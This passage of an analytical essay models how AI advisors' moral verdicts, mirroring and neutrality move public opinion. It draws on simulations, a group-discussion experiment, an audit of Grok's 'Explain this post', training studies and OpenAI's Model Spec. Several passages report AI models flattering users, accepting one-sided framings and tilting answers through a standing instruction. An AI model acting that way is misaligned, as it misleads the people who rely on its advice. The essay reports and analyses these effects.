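With a shared draw, the average fluctuates because nothing cancels out within a round. The balanced answer avoids both this fluctuation and the scatter.

The advisor's average verdict is 0.5 in both of the last two rows, but only the yes-or-no verdicts push the groups apart, so mirroring is hard to judge from the average.

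The ranking of these effects is more reliable than their sizes. If α is 0.014, roughly what might remain after several months, and β is 0.2, the fixed verdict moves the average by only 0.9 points.

### When people ignore distant answers

Balanced answers have a larger advantage over yes-or-no verdicts under bounded confidence. If people ignore any answer more than 0.5 away from their own opinion and give its weight to their starting opinion instead, someone at 0.25 responds to "wrong" (0) but not to "right" (1), and someone at 0.75 does the reverse.

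| Design | Average opinion | Where the groups end up |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed verdict of "right" | 0.525 | 0.25 and 0.80 |
| Separate draws, "right" 70% of the time | 0.51 | 0.235 and 0.785 |
| Separate draws, "right" 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.225 and 0.775 |
| A balanced answer of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.70 |

Every mixture of yes-or-no verdicts now widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.55. The fixed verdict also loses three quarters of its effect on the average, because half the public ignores it. The balanced answer is only 0.25 away from each group, so it still narrows the gap to 0.4.

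A balanced answer can also be too far from people's views to influence them. If the groups start at 0.1 and 0.9 and people ignore any answer more than 0.3 from their own view, both groups ignore an answer of 0.5 but still accept a verdict that confirms their view. In this case, some mirroring could make opinions more moderate. With κ = 0.5, a person at 0.1 gets an answer of 0.3, which is close enough to accept, and their group moves to 0.14.

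### Neutrality, agreement and knowledge of the user

A simulation gives some support to the idea that neutral answers matter most where people hear only one side. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Each group had either four very similar people or seven people with more varied backgrounds. Over seven rounds, each person rated the statement on a five-point scale and exchanged ratings and brief reasons with someone else. In most versions, they also consulted an AI model instructed to agree, disagree or stay neutral. Some models received the person's previous answer or a profile with details such as religion.

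Grisold and Schneider compared the final average ratings with those from discussions without AI. A neutral model without personal information changed the average by 0.069 points in mixed groups and by 0.123 points in like-minded ones. Neutral models still had less effect than the other models in both kinds of group.

The working model may explain the difference. In the model, a balanced answer raises a like-minded group at 0.25 by 5 points but does not move the average of a mixed group centred on 0.5.

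Profiles made little difference to neutral models but increased the effect of models that took a side. In mixed groups, a disagreeing model changed the average by 0.123 points without personal information and by 0.211 points with a profile. Giving the model only the person's previous answer did not produce this increase. In the working model, a profile seems to raise the advisor weight, perhaps because the AI can choose arguments that suit the person. Adding memory to a slanted advisor could therefore increase the effect of its slant even if the slant stays the same.

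However, language models also played all the people. A model told to play a religious conservative may respond to religious arguments more predictably than a real one would, and Grisold and Schneider warn that such simulations understate differences within social groups.

Their measure also records the size of a change but not its direction, so it does not show that neutral models made groups more moderate. Two random simulations rarely end with exactly the same average, so the measure would be above zero even if the AI had no effect. The like-minded groups were also smaller, which could have made their averages vary more by chance.

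An experiment found that an AI can change who talks to whom without changing many opinions. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, recruited 557 Americans for 60 online sessions. In each session, participants discussed a political topic they disagreed on, in groups of two to four. After each three-minute round, they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

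In a third of the sessions, people wrote all their own messages. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages that firmly expressed the user's position ("individual assistance"). In the rest, it suggested messages that also acknowledged what others in the group thought and looked for common ground ("relational assistance").

Huq and colleagues measured how strongly people clustered with those who agreed with them, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means opinions are unrelated to group membership. With relational assistance, clustering fell by 0.135 over the session, a significant difference from sessions without AI. Individual assistance did not significantly change clustering, but the average opinions of different groups moved further apart than they did without AI.

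People changed their position in only 6.4% of cases, so the groups differed mainly because people moved between them. About a third of participants switched groups after each round in all three conditions, but the groups they chose differed by condition. Participants who wrote many friendly messages tended to end up in groups with more varied opinions.

Who talks to whom affects how much peers narrow a disagreement. If two equal camps have no advisor and r is the clustering score, the working model gives

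final gap = (1 − β) · starting gap / (1 − β · r).

With a starting gap of 0.5 and a β of 0.5, the gap stays at 0.5 if people talk only to their own camp (r = 1) and falls to 0.25 if they mix freely (r = 0), a larger reduction than the balanced answer achieved. A fall in clustering of the size found in the experiment, from 0.135 to 0, would narrow the gap only from 0.27 to 0.25.

The suggestions had this effect partly because people used them readily. The AI supplied 37% of messages in the relational sessions and 45% in the individual ones, and people sent 96% of these unchanged. The friendlier tone may therefore have hidden some disagreement. An advisor that helps someone write to an estranged brother could similarly affect whether the two keep talking, but the experiment involved strangers who met for about half an hour.

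### Instructions and training

A single line in an advisor's standing instructions can tilt its answers for all users. Tsirtsis and colleagues found such a line when they audited "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses Grok to give background on posts. They gave Grok the instructions that X had published and had it explain 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, five times each. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported.

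Grok tended to support the post, but more so when the post opposed abortion. For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of its claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, more than half supported the post and only 4% opposed it. The estimated difference in support was 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

To find the cause, Tsirtsis and colleagues removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. When they removed the one asking for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference in support fell by 20 points, and neither it nor the smaller difference in opposition was statistically significant. The other guidelines did not have this effect, although one made the claims more neutral and another made them less so.

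Across all the posts, claims against abortion outnumbered claims for abortion rights by about 14% of all claims. If neutral claims score 0.5, the average claim is 7 points from the middle. In the working model, with the weights in the first table, that would move an evenly divided public by 1.4 points. This assumes readers give an explanation of someone else's post as much weight as a verdict they asked for, which nobody has tested. The posts were also about a decade old and covered only one topic.

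It is harder to change a model precisely through training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to improve a small model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. In each, a character has two duties and cannot fulfil both. The model wrote eight answers at a time, compared them in pairs and learned from its own preferences.

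The training made the model's verdicts depend less on the order of the options. It also reduced the share of indirect replies to everyday requests for advice from 25.5% to 6.2%. But the model still sided with both people in a conflict almost as often as before. It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%) and became slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable.

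De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest premise, the one the user supplies. If a man writes that his sister "abandoned" their mother, a decisive advisor may condemn her without asking what happened. In the working model, rewarding verdicts reduces scatter and moves answers further from 0.5, but leaves mirroring (κ) about the same. An audit that only repeated questions or reordered the options would therefore record an improvement.

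### OpenAI's stated policy

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, described the aim as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". That aim is closest to the balanced answer in the table.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not lean towards one side because of hints about what the user would like. If models followed this rule, κ would be close to zero unless people asked for agreement.

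Personalization should not weaken the rule either. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that customization and personalization in ChatGPT should never override principles above the lowest level of authority. Tone and style are at that lowest level, but objectivity is above it. A model may therefore learn that a user likes short answers, but it should not learn to tell them they are right.

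OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A rule like this would forbid deliberately tilting answers about abortion, but an instruction written for another purpose could still tilt them. Users would therefore still depend on audits like the one of Grok.

OpenAI accepts that models often have to act on moral questions where no single answer would satisfy everyone, and that greater intelligence does not settle which values should prevail. It wants models to follow a published order of authority among instructions. It argues that if it instead trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That argument concerns which requests a model should follow, but it applies at least as strongly to the verdicts a model gives.

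OpenAI says it writes detailed rules partly because they reduce variation between answers to similar prompts. In the working model, this raises shared randomness (ρ). That does little harm if the shared answer is balanced, but if it is a verdict, everyone gets the same randomly drawn verdict instead of a separate draw each.

Written rules leave room for interpretation, too. When OpenAI used a model to rank answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, the company noted that the ranking would depend partly on which model it used, because the document does not settle every case. Two models could both apply a standard of balance but differ on which viewpoints are significant enough to include.

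The Model Spec also partly describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave in the future, usually up to three months ahead. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT cleared both people of blame in 45% of conflicts, which falls short of objectivity. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If models follow it, they should be less likely to accept a one-sided account of a quarrel.

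### Declining to answer

An advisor that declines to give a verdict leaves the average and the spread of opinion unchanged, at least in the model. But a refusal doesn't help someone who has to decide tonight whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair.

People whom an advisor turns away may also ask a different one. If half of them go to an advisor that always says "right", average opinion moves by 5 points, half as far as if that advisor had answered everyone. The cautious company would not affect opinion itself, but it would leave a less cautious company to do so.

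An advisor also has to recognize which questions are open. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues made their untrained model more consistent by putting four worked examples in its instructions. The examples also reduced how often it sided with both people in a conflict, from 45.3% to 26.8%. But the model then labeled 32 of 587 clear-cut cases as impossible to resolve, up from 5. It also accepted the user's framing in 29% of everyday requests for advice.

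A developer takes a position on a question by treating it as open. The version of the Model Spec that TechRadar described used "Do Black lives matter?" as an example and recommended an unequivocal yes. Few people would want a survey of viewpoints in reply to that question, but people disagree about which other questions are settled enough to answer the same way.

### Showing several positions

A balanced answer helps people more than a refusal because it shows them the considerations on each side. However, it also weakens a large majority, lowering average opinion from 0.9 to 0.82 with the weights in the first table. This would be a loss on a question such as whether a parent may beat a child. Grisold and Schneider suggest that regulators could require a "be neutral" instruction to counter extreme views, but warn that it could also reduce the diversity of opinion.

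Exact balance is difficult. One side's argument has to come first, and one may be more vivid or easier to understand. If the overall effect is an answer of 0.55 instead of 0.5, an evenly divided public moves by 1 point. This shift is small, but it does not cancel out because everyone gets the same slant.

Readers may also remember only the side they already favoured. The balanced answer would then have the same effect as a verdict that always agrees with them, and the groups in the first table would move apart to 0.20 and 0.80. Asking people to state the best argument against their own view before they leave might help, though it would make asking a quick question more effort. People who wrote essays with two assistants in different roles reported feeling overwhelmed more often than people who used one.

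People in personal conflicts may take a balanced answer as approval. Cheng and colleagues left neutral advice out of their experiments because participants tended to read it that way. To get a man to consider his wife's side of a quarrel, an AI advisor may have to say plainly that he could be in the wrong.

### Keeping answers consistent for each user

A company could have its advisor remember the verdict it gave each person and repeat it if they asked again. This would stop people from retrying until they got the answer they wanted. If the advisor is equally likely to give either verdict and users retry half of all unwelcome answers, two thirds of them end up with a verdict they like, compared with half if the first verdict stands.

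The drawback is that a chance verdict gains influence each time the advisor repeats it. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the advisor weight is 0.1, and each consultation begins from the opinion the last one produced. After ten fresh coin tosses, a person will typically be about 11 points from where they started. If the advisor instead repeats its first verdict ten times, they will be 33 points away, with half the public at 0.83 and half at 0.17, depending only on their first toss.

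An advisor should also change its verdict when it learns something important. If a woman mentions in her second conversation that her husband has been violent, repeating earlier advice to forgive him could be dangerous. But this also lets people keep adding facts until the verdict changes. The advisor could limit this by stating its earlier verdict and the new fact that changed it.

Consistency is harder to maintain when the model changes. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones. Someone who returned to an old conversation about a dilemma could therefore get a second opinion without asking for one. To prevent this, a company would have to store people's moral questions along with its verdicts, and make new models argue for verdicts they would not otherwise give.

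### Staggering updates

OpenAI's release notes list at least five changes to ChatGPT's Instant models between January and May 2026. The company described most of them as improvements in style, tone or quality. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that moving instructions to a different place could change many verdicts, so an update can affect moral advice even if it isn't about morality.

If an update reverses the advisor's verdict on a question from "wrong" to "right" for everyone, average opinion moves from 0.4 to 0.6 with the weights used in the first table. If all users get the update at once, half of this 20-point change happens in the first round. If a tenth of users get it in each of ten rounds, opinion never moves by more than 2 points in a round, which leaves time to notice the change and stop it, although opinion still ends up at 0.6 if nobody does.

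Keeping several models in use permanently would have a more lasting effect. If equal shares of the public used four models with independent verdicts, the typical fluctuation from shared draws would fall from 5.8 points to 2.9. That reduction depends on the verdicts being independent, but even models from different companies often reach the same verdict.

Gradual releases also have drawbacks. Until everyone has the new version, two people with the same problem get different advice depending on when their accounts were updated, and some people get improvements late. A slower release of the GPT-4o update that flattered users would have exposed fewer people to it, but a slow release of the correction would have prolonged the harm. A company might therefore release new versions gradually and withdraw bad ones immediately for everyone.

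Who gets an update first also matters. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to eligible paying customers but not to people on free plans. If a new model's moral verdicts differ from the old one's, a release like this makes advice vary with what people can afford. Releasing updates in random order would avoid that and let researchers compare people who had the new model with otherwise similar people still waiting for it.
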